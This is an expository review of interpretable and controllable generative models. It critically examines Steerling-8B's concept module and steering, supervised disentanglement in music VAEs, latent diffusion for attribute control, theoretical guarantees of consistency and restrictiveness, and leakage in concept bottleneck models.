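Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, *h* = (1.5, 1.0), and the output vector for "goal" is (1, 0.5). The score is then 1.5 × 1 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.0. If the embedding for "football" is (1.2, 0.4) and its activation is 0.9, the concept supplies (1.08, 0.36) of the hidden state and 1.26 of the score. The other parts work in the same way:

| Part | Activation | Share of *h* | Share of the score |
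|---|---|---|---|
| Football (known) | 0.9 | (1.08, 0.36) | 1.26 |
| Cookery (known) | 0.2 | (−0.10, 0.04) | −0.08 |
| An unknown concept | 0.8 | (0.40, 0.24) | 0.52 |
| Residual | – | (0.12, 0.36) | 0.30 |
| Total | – | (1.50, 1.00) | 2.00 |

The shares add up because the output layer is linear. If a user sets "football" to 0 and leaves the other parts unchanged, the score drops by exactly 1.26. Post-hoc methods, which analyse a model after ordinary training, can usually only estimate such an effect.

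But the sum would be exact for any embeddings, because the residual is defined as the remainder. If we replace the embedding for "football" with an arbitrary vector, (0.2, −0.4), its share of the score becomes 0, the residual's share rises to 1.56, and the total is still 2.0. So an exact sum isn't evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

The table also doesn't show where the 0.9 came from. The transformer computes the hidden state through many layers before the module reads any concepts from it. The table would look the same if those layers had selected "goal" because of a memorised phrase and activated "football" as a by-product. A concept can also contribute to a token's score without favouring that token over another. If "football" adds 1.33 to the score of "match", it slightly favours "match" over "goal".

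Madsen and colleagues accept that their guarantee covers particular questions about an output, not every part of the network. In *simulus shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, simulus objects that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. This objection is too strong for the last step, where activations do change the scores, but it holds for the layers before the module, where most of the computation happens.

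### Does the cost grow with scale?

To measure the module's effect on loss, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without it. They compared the lowest loss that each of these four families reached for a given amount of compute. They describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list span only a factor of about 17 without the module and 31 with it. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more compute than the largest budget in the study, and there is no model of that size without the module to compare it with.

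Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module raises the loss by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. Their fits, however, show a change in how fast the loss falls. Ten times more compute lowers the loss of left-to-right models by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%. If these trends continued, the module would eventually improve a model. Madsen and colleagues give a more ordinary explanation. The concept list has the same length in every model, so the module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B, and it handicaps small models most. The results support the claim that the increase in loss doesn't grow over the range tested, but they don't establish that it is fixed.

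The fits predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72, but the prediction was fairly good for such a long extrapolation.

The study also tracked four measures of interpretability. For each, the table gives the value predicted for Steerling-8B from the smaller models' compute, and the model's values after its main training and after further training to follow instructions.

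| Metric | What it measures | Predicted | Actual | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Errors in detecting a chunk's concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Linear dependence between *k* and *u* | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of the score from *k* and *u*, ignoring signs | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
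| Concept alignment (higher is better) | How well a concept's name fits the tokens it favours most, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

All four metrics improved with compute in both families that had the module. But Guide Labs designed the metrics itself, and they are less informative than they look. The first two are training losses, and the reconstruction loss directly encourages a high concept contribution. Concept alignment wasn't a training target in the scaling study, so its improvement is more informative, although Mistral Small was again the judge.

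The concept loss is low mainly because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about 8 of the 33,732 concepts to each test chunk. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022. This calculation is rough, but it means that a rounded loss of 0.002 is weak evidence of how well Steerling-8B detects concepts.

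Concept contribution has a different weakness. It counts the unknown concepts as a success, so a model that used no known concepts could still get a value of 1. In the example with "goal", the known concepts add 1.18 to the score, the unknown concept adds 0.52 and the residual adds 0.30. The metric is (1.18 + 0.52)/2.00 = 0.85, but the known concepts account for only 0.59 of that.

The independence loss did not improve reliably. Steerling-8B's loss was lower than predicted from compute, but at 1.55 it was much higher than the 0.62 predicted by a more detailed fit that treated parameters and tokens separately. The loss also rose sharply late in the first stage of training and again during instruction training. Small experiments hadn't revealed the first rise. A schedule that masked more and more of the text had also done better in those experiments, but at full size it damaged the model's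 general knowledge until Guide Labs changed the schedule.

### Steering the finished model

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, the program adds the concept's embedding to the hidden state in several transformer layers before the concept module. This is more like using steering vectors with an image generator than intervening on a concept unit. Unlike those vectors, the embedding is already part of the model, so nobody has to estimate it from examples.

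Madsen and colleagues tested 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for writing quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
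| Steering, after the first training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the first stage, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. The layer of named concepts alone had not made the model steerable, because training had never included an added embedding. The second stage therefore included short periods that trained the model to respond to one. In a separate comparison, these periods raised the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24. Much of the stronger response therefore probably came from the rest of the second stage.

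Steering expresses concepts more strongly than prompting does, but the two perform about equally well overall, and prompting needs no concept module. The figures for prompting come from the model after the first stage. Suppressing a concept is a more distinctive use of steering, since telling a model to avoid a subject may not work. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates suppression on a prompt that had led the model to write instructions for explosives.

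Even with an exact split, suppressing a concept can change the scores of unrelated words. Subtracting the contribution of the concept "academic and commercial publishing" lowered the scores of words about publishing, as intended, but raised the scores of unrelated words to which the concept had contributed negatively, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues now subtract only the positive contributions.

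### Comparison with other language models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times more compute. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The other models averaged between 48.2% (LLaMA 2) and 67.3% (OLMo 2), with a mean of 57.8%. Steerling-8B's score was about 11% below that mean in relative terms. The claim that it comes within about 10% of its peers is based on this comparison.

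The gap was larger after instruction training. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about 26% lower than the mean of 45.4% for five other models. It beat LLaMA 2, but LLaDA, another diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, reached 54.7%.

Steerling-8B was trained with less compute than its peers and on different data. Both differences could account for much of the two gaps, so neither gap shows how much interpretability lowers performance. To isolate the effect of the module, someone would have to train the same model without it. The peers all date from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model of this kind could compete with current ones.

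### An outside test

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing the activations of Steerling-8B's named concepts could correct the model's mistakes. They gave the model 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. It detected 51 of the hazards. For the cases written by physicians, the researchers chose the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard and set their activations by hand.

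The best setting, which switched these concepts off, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29. Basu and colleagues conclude that the interventions worked no better than random disturbance. They suggest that the concepts contribute very little to the output, because 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01.

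That explanation is doubtful. With 33,732 concepts, the remaining 0.08% still amounts to about 27 per case, which is more than the 8 or so labels on a typical chunk. (Basu and colleagues also describe the concepts as medical, but medicine accounts for only about 8% of them.)

The result for random concepts suggests a problem with the test. These concepts had an average activation of about 0.0001, so setting them to 0 should have changed almost nothing, yet 55 of the 132 answers changed. The answers probably varied between runs, which would hide any moderate effect of steering. The model could also barely do the task, since it raised the alarm for 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones. Finally, the researchers set activations in the concept module, whereas Guide Labs steers by adding embeddings in earlier layers.

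The test is therefore weak evidence that the concepts have no effect. But it does count against the idea that a user can correct a mistake by finding the concepts linked to it and changing their values, because none of the settings that Basu and colleagues tried corrected more answers than it made wrong.

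## Does moving a tied dimension change that property and nothing else?

After an intervention on an image or a text, a classifier or another language model usually has to judge whether the concept appeared. For a short melody, a program can count the notes or identify the scale exactly, before and after the intervention. Music is therefore a good place to test whether a slider changes its own property by a predictable amount and leaves the other properties alone.

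### Equal scores, unequal control

Pati and Lerch (2021), in *Is Disentanglement Enough?*, used a synthetic collection of two-bar melodies called dMelodies. Each melody plays the notes of four chords one after another, and nine properties define it: the key note, the octave, the scale, the rhythm of each bar, and whether each of the four chords runs up or down. They trained VAEs with three different penalties, each tying one dimension to each property:

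- I-VAE attaches a linear classifier to each tied dimension, and the classifier has to predict the property's category from that one number.
- S2-VAE scales each property to lie between 0 and 1 and pulls the dimension towards that value, as Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues did in their experiments with few labels.
- AR-VAE puts pairs of examples in the right order.

All three scored far above β-VAE on two of the usual measures, the mutual information gap and separated attribute predictability, with no major differences between them. They also reconstructed more than 90% of the music correctly, while unsupervised models had averaged about 50% on the same data.

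To test control, Pati and Lerch encoded a melody, moved one tied dimension to six evenly spaced values across the range seen in the validation data, and decoded each result. They recorded the changes in an attribute-change matrix, whose entry *A*(*m*, *n*) is the number of the six variations in which property *n* differs from the original after a move along the dimension tied to property *m*. For example, if moving the dimension for the first bar's rhythm changes that rhythm in five variations, the scale in two and nothing else, its row has a 5 under the rhythm, a 2 under the scale and zeros elsewhere. They averaged the counts over 1,024 melodies and three random seeds, then divided each row by its largest entry, which would turn the 5 and the 2 into 1 and 0.4. If each dimension changed only its own property, the matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

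β-VAE did worst, since most of its dimensions changed several properties at once. Among the supervised models, I-VAE and S2-VAE had clearly fewer side effects than AR-VAE, which is Pati and Lerch's own method. The scale was the property that most often changed by accident in all three. Pati and Lerch suggest that it is the most complex of the nine, and a single wrong note can also be enough to take a melody out of its scale.

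The matrix measures how selective a slider is, but not how strong or predictable its effect is. If the rhythm changed in only 0.5 of the six variations on average and the scale in 0.2, the row would again be 1 and 0.4. The matrix also counts any change, whatever its direction.

### What the decoder does between the examples

Two kinds of plot show where the difference in control comes from. For the data plot, Pati and Lerch encoded the test melodies and plotted each one as a dot, with the tied dimension on the horizontal axis, another dimension on the vertical axis, and the property as the colour. For the surface plot, they instead decoded a grid of points over the same two dimensions, with the other dimensions fixed at random values, and coloured each point by the property of the resulting melody.

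The data plots looked good for all three models, with the colours neatly separated along the tied dimension. The surface plots did not:

| Model | What the decoder did |
|---|---|
| I-VAE | The tied dimension changed the rhythm and the other dimension hardly did, but only 5 of the 28 possible rhythms appeared, in a different order from the encoder's. |
| S2-VAE | The rhythm changed gradually along its dimension, but moving the untied dimension changed the scale. |
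| AR-VAE | The scale did not change at all along its own dimension, and many points gave melodies with no valid value for the property. |

Some regions of the latent space decode to melodies for which a property has no valid value. For example, the notes may fit none of the three scales in the data, or a chord may run neither up nor down. Pati and Lerch call these regions holes. The encoder places no melodies there, so the decoder never learned to decode points there. To measure the holes, Pati and Lerch proposed the latent density ratio, which is the share of 10,000 decoded latent points with a valid value for a property, averaged over the properties. The ratio was 0.544 for S2-VAE, 0.448 for I-VAE and 0.244 for AR-VAE. In AR-VAE, a property of a decoded melody therefore had no valid value about three times out of four.

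AR-VAE's low ratio may come partly from its conflict with the prior. In the data plot for the scale, its melodies did not lie around the origin, where points drawn from a standard normal would fall. The ratio alone also doesn't measure control, because a decoder that turned every point into the same valid melody would score 1.

The test suits AR-VAE badly in one respect, because its penalty was designed for quantities and the nine properties are categories, which Pati and Lerch had to number (major 0, harmonic minor ½, blues 1). But S2-VAE was also designed for quantities and used the same numbers, and Pati and Lerch could not explain why it did better. I-VAE suits categories, but it was not entirely predictable either. Its classifier ignores the order of the categories, so moving along one tied dimension turned the third chord from up to down, while moving the same way along another turned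 the fourth from down to up. In individual examples, most moves along a tied dimension still changed only the intended property with all three methods.

Pati and Lerch conclude that disentanglement scores reflect a strong encoder, while control needs a strong decoder. This fits how the penalties work, since all three compare the latent values with the property and none measures the decoded melody.

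Newer work on audio has the same gap in testing. In *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation*, Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues (2026) retrained three models that split a recording into one embedding for timbre and another for structure, such as pitch and rhythm. They found that evaluations of such models had concentrated on the generated sound and neglected the embeddings. In one model, a simple classifier identified the chord type from the structure embedding 46% of the time, and adding the timbre embedding raised this by 31 percentage points, so the timbre embedding held much of the information about harmony. Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues cite Pati and Lerch for the view that disentangled representations are necessary but not sufficient for control. The 2021 experiments support the claim that they are not sufficient, but it is more doubtful that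 they are necessary, because a model with no tied dimensions has since given the best control in a direct comparison.

### Asking for a value and measuring the result

That comparison comes from Pettenò and colleagues, in their 2025 work on conditional diffusion. They started with an ordinary VAE for four-bar melodies, with 256 latent dimensions and no information about musical properties, and froze it. For each property they then trained a small diffusion model, which learns to produce latent vectors instead of melodies. To generate a melody with a given pitch range, the program works as follows:

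1. It draws 256 random numbers as a starting vector.
2. The diffusion model, which also receives the requested pitch range, removes noise from the vector in 100 steps.
3. The frozen decoder turns the finished vector into a melody.

This is a form of latent constraint, a method that gets a particular kind of output from an unconditional model by restricting which latent vectors reach its decoder. The property needs no smooth formula, because the diffusion model only sees its value as an input. At each step the program also exaggerates the effect of the request, by classifier-free guidance:

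guided prediction = 4 × (prediction with the request) − 3 × (prediction without it).

If the network predicts 0.5 for an entry of the noise with the request and 0.4 without it, the program uses 0.8, which is four times as far from 0.4 as 0.5 is. Pettenò and colleagues found this step essential.

They compared the method with VAEs that had the pointwise or the pairwise penalty, and with two conditional VAEs that, like the diffusion models, were trained on the frozen model's latent vectors. Much as a user would, they requested values of the property, evenly spaced from 0 to the 99th percentile of real melodies. They then computed the correlation between the requested values and those in the generated melodies.

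| Method | Contour | Note density | Pitch range | Rhythm complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise penalty | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Pairwise penalty (AR-VAE) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.51 |
| Conditional VAE on latents, plain input | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Conditional VAE on latents, encoded input | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion on latents | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

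The diffusion models did best on every property, by a large margin except on note density. Their melodies were also closer to real ones than the unconditional VAE's, with distances of 17.5 to 31.7 against 41.4. The conditional VAEs also set the whole latent vector, but except on note density they gave no better control than the pointwise penalty. Control therefore also depends on how well the latent values are chosen.

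The improvement requires a separate diffusion model for each property, with about 43 million parameters, and each melody takes 100 denoising steps instead of a change to one number. The program also starts from noise, so it writes a new melody rather than editing an existing one. Pettenò and colleagues mention editing as future work.

### Why reconstructions hide the problem

These correlations seem to contradict the companion study, in which Pettenò and colleagues reported rank correlations above 0.99 for both penalties, using much the same data, architecture and settings. For pitch range, the correlation under the pairwise penalty was 0.998 in that study but 0.004 in this one.

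The companion study measured reconstructions of real melodies and never moved the tied dimension on its own. If reconstruction is accurate, the decoded melody has nearly the same value of the property as the original, so the test mostly measures whether the encoder put the originals in order. A high score on this test therefore doesn't establish Pettenò and colleagues' claim that one can obtain a desired property by moving along the dimension.

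If the decoder ignores the tied dimension and uses another that holds a copy of the property, moving the tied dimension has no effect, yet the model still gets a perfect score on the reconstruction test. A decoder may also use both copies. For example, suppose the encoder gives two dimensions the same value, (range − 12)/6, and the decoder computes range = 12 + 3*z*₁ + 3*z*₂. Reconstructions then give a correlation of 1. If someone sets *z*₁ and draws *z*₂ independently from the prior, the correlation between *z*₁ and the resulting range drops to 1/√2, or about 0.71. With four dimensions contributing equally, it is 0.5, roughly the value obtained with the pointwise penalty for pitch range and rhythm complexity. A trained decoder is more complicated, but with 255 other dimensions that also help to determine the notes, some sharing seems very likely, and neither penalty discourages it.

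Two other differences between the tests probably widen the gap. The companion study used rank correlation, while the later one used Pearson correlation, which also drops when the relationship is curved. Evenly spaced requests also include many rare values. Contour has a roughly exponential distribution, so about half of the requests would fall in the range of the top 10% of real melodies. The decoder was trained on few examples in that range, and all the tied models tended to overshoot the requested contour. The diffusion models were given the same requests, though, and did much better.

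So the correlations above 0.99 are evidence about how well the dimensions encode their properties, but they are little evidence about whether moving a dimension changes only its property. The Box-Cox penalty, which matched the prior best in the companion study, wasn't part of the later comparison, and how well it provides control under direct intervention is still unknown.

### How much is the missing scale to blame?

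Unlike the pointwise penalty, the pairwise penalty leaves the scale of the tied dimension unknown. Pettenò and colleagues attribute the near-zero correlation for pitch range to this.

It can't be the whole explanation. Correlation does not depend on the units, so a slider with the wrong scale but a straight-line effect would still score 1. A strongly curved effect would lower the score only a little. If the pitch range grew 2.7-fold with each unit increase in the latent value, evenly spaced settings from −2 to 2 would still correlate with the result at about 0.90. As long as the output rises with the dimension, the score stays well above 0.

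The unknown scale could be a bigger problem if it put the requests outside the region that the encoder uses, in the holes that Pati and Lerch found. This may have happened for some properties. It looks less likely for pitch range, because in the companion study the distribution of the tied dimension overlapped with the standard normal by 0.79 with the pairwise penalty and 0.78 with the pointwise one. Similar settings would therefore have fallen within the region the encoder uses about equally often, yet the correlations were 0.004 and 0.47 respectively. I think the more likely cause is a decoder that largely ignores the dimension, or a bad training run.

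Averaged over the four properties, the correlation was 0.25 for the pairwise penalty, 0.59 for the pointwise penalty and 0.90 for the diffusion models. By this rough measure, about half of the improvement from the worst method to the best comes with the switch to the pointwise penalty, which fixes the scale in advance. The two penalties also differ in other ways, however, and for rhythm complexity the switch made no difference.

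A simple test could show whether the scale or the decoder caused the near-zero correlation. One could measure the scale after training, by encoding a set of melodies, and use it to translate the requests. A correlation that then rose to at least the level of the pointwise penalty would mean the scale was the cause, while one that stayed near 0 would mean it was the decoder. The published comparison doesn't include this step.

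### Properties that move together

Even a decoder that uses every tied dimension properly has trouble controlling two properties separately if they rarely vary separately in the data. In the folk melodies that Pati and Lerch used in 2020, rhythmic complexity and note density had a correlation of about 0.89. A bar with more notes is more likely to have one off the beat. The tied dimension for rhythmic complexity had an interpretability score of 0.83, against about 0.99 for the other three properties. In the surface plots, rhythmic complexity was the only musical property that did not rise steadily along its own dimension.

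To see what a user of that slider is asking for, suppose that both properties are standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and follow a joint normal distribution. Among bars with average density, complexity then has a standard deviation of only √(1 − 0.89²) ≈ 0.46. About one bar in 44 has a complexity of at least 2, but among bars with average density fewer than one in 100,000 does, because 2 is 4.4 standard deviations above their mean. The training data may contain no such bar. In real music, a bar with a complexity of 2 typically has a density of about 1.8.

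Given this request, a decoder can produce a bar unlike any it learned from, or it can raise the density too. When Pati and Lerch tied strongly correlated properties in one model, they saw signs of both failures, with less coherent music and poor control over some properties. They doubt that a useful model needs independent control over such properties, and suggest separate models for users who want to adjust each one. That is sensible for a composer who wants a livelier tune, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what rhythmic complexity does on its own.

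The VAE's prior adds to the problem because it treats the dimensions as independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves that if the true factors are correlated and the prior's dimensions are not, an entangled model can reach the best possible fit to the data but a disentangled one cannot. For the two properties above, the sum (complexity + density)/√2 has a variance of 1.89, the difference (complexity − density)/√2 has a variance of 0.11, and the two are uncorrelated. After rescaling, they match a standard normal prior perfectly. Training a model only to fit the data would therefore favor one dimension for how busy a bar is and another for how complex it is given its number of notes.

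*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) argues that even with full supervision, no model can store correlated factors in independent parts of the latent space. The paper proposes a weaker requirement, conditional independence. The parts may be related across the data set, but once a property's value is known, its part of the latent space should give no further information about the other parts. For instance, among bars with the same number of notes, the density dimension should not vary with rhythmic complexity.

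A diffusion model learns which latent vectors go with a requested value in real melodies. Real melodies with high rhythmic complexity tend to have more notes, so a model asked for high complexity should tend to add notes too. This probably improves both the realism of the music and the correlations between requested and measured values, but it means that the method doesn't try to hold other properties constant. Pettenò and colleagues measured only the property they had requested, so their results don't show whether other properties changed too.

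Steering vectors have the same problem. *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026) computes a pitch direction in an already trained music transformer by subtracting the model's average internal activations on low-pitched music from those on high-pitched music. It computes a direction for note duration in the same way. In the paper's orchestral data, high passages tend to have short notes, and the absolute cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.49 and peaked at 0.81 in one layer. At that peak, a step of length 1 along the duration direction is also a step of 0.81 along the pitch direction.

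The remedy is to subtract the part of the duration direction that lies along the pitch direction, which leaves the two at right angles. When Prokopiou and colleagues steered both properties at once, the subtraction raised the success rate from 85.2% to 88.5%. The comparison used 1,600 generated pieces in total across four methods. If these were split evenly, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

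In a harder test, the model had to continue an opening with extreme values of both properties while being steered towards the opposite extremes. The quality score adds up how far three musical statistics differ from those of real pieces. Prokopiou and colleagues consider scores up to about 3 coherent and a score of 10 close to random notes.

| Opening | Steered towards | Success | Loss of quality |
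|---|---|---|---|
| Low, short notes | High, long notes | 96.1% | 3.03 |
| Low, long notes | High, short notes | 90.6% | 1.33 |
| High, long notes | Low, short notes | 85.6% | 2.59 |
| High, short notes | Low, long notes | 82.2% | 5.80 |

In this experiment, at least, the distance from the opening seems to have affected quality more than the rarity of the requested combination did. The worst result was for low, long notes, a common combination, after an opening with high, short ones. Prokopiou and colleagues attribute this to the effort of overriding an extreme high-pitched opening. The unusual combinations, high music with long notes and low music with short notes, fell in the middle, though they should have come out worst if rarity were the main cause of poor quality.

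### Type of model, number of dimensions and genre

The results so far come from a few model designs and collections of music. Bryan-Kinns, Zhang and colleagues (2023) varied both in *Exploring Variational Auto-Encoder Architectures, Configurations, and Datasets for Generative Music Explainable AI*. They first compared two models on single bars of Irish folk music. MeasureVAE uses the pairwise penalty to tie four dimensions to four musical properties. AdversarialVAE feeds the same properties to the decoder and uses an adversary, as a Fader Network does, to remove them from the latent vector.

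With 256 latent dimensions, MeasureVAE reconstructed 99.5% of the test music correctly and AdversarialVAE 95.0%. AdversarialVAE scored higher on what Bryan-Kinns and colleagues call attribute independence, for example 0.94 against 0.81 for rhythmic complexity. The name is misleading, because the score is the highest rank correlation between a property and any latent dimension. It measures how strongly the property is encoded, not whether the other properties change. The score is even harder to interpret for AdversarialVAE, because a high correlation with the latent vector would mean that the adversary had failed.

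Raising the note density of a melody tended to raise its rhythmic complexity as a side effect, more so in MeasureVAE (a correlation of 0.34) than in AdversarialVAE (0.18). In one example, MeasureVAE added notes as an upward run that also made the rhythm more complex. However, the intervention shifted the whole latent vector, not just the tied dimension, along the line between the average vector of melodies with a high value of the property and the average of those with a low value. If dense melodies are usually complex, moving along that line to raise density also raises complexity. The side effects may therefore reflect the data as much as the model.

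In the second experiment, Bryan-Kinns and colleagues trained MeasureVAE on four kinds of music (Irish folk, Turkish makam, Bach and pop). They tried seven sizes of latent space, from 4 to 256 dimensions, and tied either two or four dimensions in each. With four dimensions, all tied, the model reconstructed only 77% to 92% of the music because it had no free dimensions to encode anything else. With 32 dimensions, it reconstructed over 99% for every genre, and larger spaces helped little more. They recommend 32 or 64 dimensions for general use.

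The interpretability scores depended more on the property and the genre than on the size of the latent space. With four tied dimensions and a latent space of 32 or more, note density scored at least 0.97 in all four genres. Rhythmic complexity scored about 0.80 for Irish folk music but 0.94 or higher for the other three genres, and the average jump between neighbouring notes was hardest to encode in pop and Turkish music. The Turkish melodies were rhythmically more complex than the Irish ones and scored much better, so complexity alone doesn't explain the low Irish score. Rhythmic complexity may correlate strongly with note density in the Irish music, as it did in Pati and Lerch's Scottish and Irish melodies (0.89), and this could have lowered the score. This is a guess, because Bryan-Kinns and colleagues don't report how the properties correlate within each genre.

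A few results fit no pattern. The score for note density fell to 0.71 for Bach and 0.58 for Turkish music with 16 dimensions, four of them tied, although it was above 0.98 with either 8 or 32 dimensions. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues looked for a cause and found none. They trained only one model per combination, so an unlucky random seed could explain the low scores. Their recommendation of 32 or 64 dimensions is well supported for reconstruction but untested for control, because the experiment never moved a tied dimension and measured the resulting music.

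## What does the constraint guarantee about the rest of the model?

The melody models with near-perfect encoding scores and poor sliders had met the terms of their training, which covered only the encoded values. Every way of tying a dimension leaves gaps, though not always the same ones:

| Constraint | What training enforces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise or pointwise penalty | Encoded examples follow the order or the values of the property | Whether the decoder uses the dimension, and whether other dimensions hold a copy |
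| Slope penalty | The property rises at a set rate along the dimension | Whether other properties change too |
| Concept loss | A named unit predicts its label | What else the unit carries, and whether later layers use it |
| Bottleneck layer | The computation passes through the layer | Whether it goes through the named units or the unknown channel |

Steerling-8B's exact split of a score belongs with the last row because it fixes how the parts add up but not what information each part holds. The constraints also apply only where training places latent vectors, so they don't prevent holes in the latent space.

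### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, split disentanglement into two conditions that can fail separately. For a dimension *z*₁ tied to stroke thickness, they are:

- Consistency: if *z*₁ stays fixed, thickness stays fixed, whatever values the other dimensions take.
- Restrictiveness: if only *z*₁ changes, nothing but thickness changes.

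Written as a formula, consistency requires

E[(*a*(*g*(*z*₁, *r*)) − *a*(*g*(*z*₁, *r*′)))²] = 0,

where *a* measures thickness and *r* and *r*′ are two random draws of the other dimensions for the same *z*₁. Restrictiveness swaps the roles. It fixes *r*, draws *z*₁ twice, and requires every other property to stay the same.

Two versions of the toy digit model show the difference. In the first, thickness is 3 + *z*₁ and slant is 10*z*₂ + 5*z*₁. Setting *z*₁ to 1 always gives a stroke of 4 pixels, so *z*₁ is consistent with thickness, but raising it by 1 also adds 5 degrees of slant. In the second, thickness is 3 + *z*₁ + *z*₂ and slant is 10*z*₂. Here *z*₁ changes only the thickness, but setting it to 1 gives a stroke of 4 pixels if *z*₂ is 0 and 5 if *z*₂ is 1.

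Someone editing an existing output mostly needs restrictiveness, while someone requesting a particular value needs consistency. The two tests on melodies roughly correspond to these properties. Pati and Lerch used an attribute-change matrix to check for side effects, which are failures of restrictiveness. Pettenò and colleagues measured the correlation between requested and generated values, which drops when consistency fails.

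If every dimension is consistent with its own property, the model is fully disentangled. For example, moving *z*₁ can't change the slant, because *z*₂ determines the slant and hasn't moved. This argument doesn't apply when only one dimension is tied.

### Which supervision guarantees which condition

Shu and colleagues prove that three kinds of supervision guarantee consistency for a property: labels, pairs of examples with the same value, and pairs marked to show which example has the higher value. None of the three guarantees restrictiveness. That guarantee requires pairs in which only this property differs.

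The proof assumes that the properties can be recovered from each example and that the generator reproduces the data and the supervision perfectly. With labels, *z*₁ stands in for the thickness label, so generated images must be paired with values of *z*₁ in the same way that real images are paired with their labels. Labels give consistency because an image with the wrong thickness for its *z*₁ would break this match.

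To see why they don't give restrictiveness, suppose that only thickness has labels, and that slant and width are independent standard normals. A generator could produce them as

slant = *z*₂ cos *z*₁ − *z*₃ sin *z*₁ and width = *z*₂ sin *z*₁ + *z*₃ cos *z*₁.

For any fixed *z*₁ this is a rotation of the two unlabelled properties, slant and width, of the same kind that the impossibility theorem relies on. It leaves their distribution unchanged, so the images and labels match the data perfectly. But with *z*₂ = 1 and *z*₃ = 0, moving *z*₁ from 0 to 1.57 changes the slant from 1 to 0 and the width from 0 to 1.

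So even perfect labels for one property, with unlimited data, can't guarantee a slider without side effects. Labels for every property would guarantee it, but nobody has a complete list of properties for photographs of faces. Pairs of images that differ in a single property are easy to render on a computer but hard to photograph. The theory doesn't always require such pairs, though. If one set of pairs differs only in smile and hair, and another only in smile and lighting, the two sets together guarantee restrictiveness for the smile.

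The pairwise penalty does not inherit the guarantee of consistency, even though it uses the same information as pairs labelled by which example has more of the property. The theorem requires the comparisons to hold for generated examples, whose latent values come from the prior. If the decoder took the note count from a copy in *z*₅, then *z*₁ would no longer order the generated melodies by note count, and this requirement would not be met. But during training, a VAE decodes only vectors from the encoder, where the two copies agree.

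Shu and colleagues tested the theory with GANs on five sets of images. For each model they trained an encoder afterwards, and scored consistency as

1 − (average squared change in *z*₁ when the property is fixed) / (average squared change between random examples).

If the two averages are 0.2 and 2.0, the score is 0.9. The supervision methods mostly produced the condition that the theory predicts. More surprisingly, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across 864 models, each trained for only one of them on one property. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the networks' built-in biases but can't explain it further. They also found that some models in the large collection from Locatello and colleagues' experiments scored high on one condition and low on the other. So on simple rendered images, training for consistency often produces restrictiveness too, but doesn't guarantee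 it.

### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

For concept bottlenecks, the corresponding failures are called leakage. A named unit may carry information beyond its concept, so changing the unit also changes something else, which breaks restrictiveness. The unknown channel may also carry a copy of the concept, so the property can vary even when the named unit is held constant, which breaks consistency.

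The first demonstrations came from classifiers. Developers can train the concept network and the head, the part that predicts the answer, jointly, in sequence (the concepts first), or independently, with the head learning from the true concept labels. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts to predict the severity of arthritis. Predicting severity from the true value of a single concept gave an average error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with only one concept unit had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as good as the 0.42 with all ten concepts, so the single unit must have carried much more information than its concept.

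Training the concept network first, without the task labels, reduces the pressure toward leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can still happen. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using these two predictions. Both concepts' true labels are "no" for every digit, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. This happened because the network outputs probabilities, which vary slightly with the digit's shape. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability of being a 4 than a digit that looks nothing like one.

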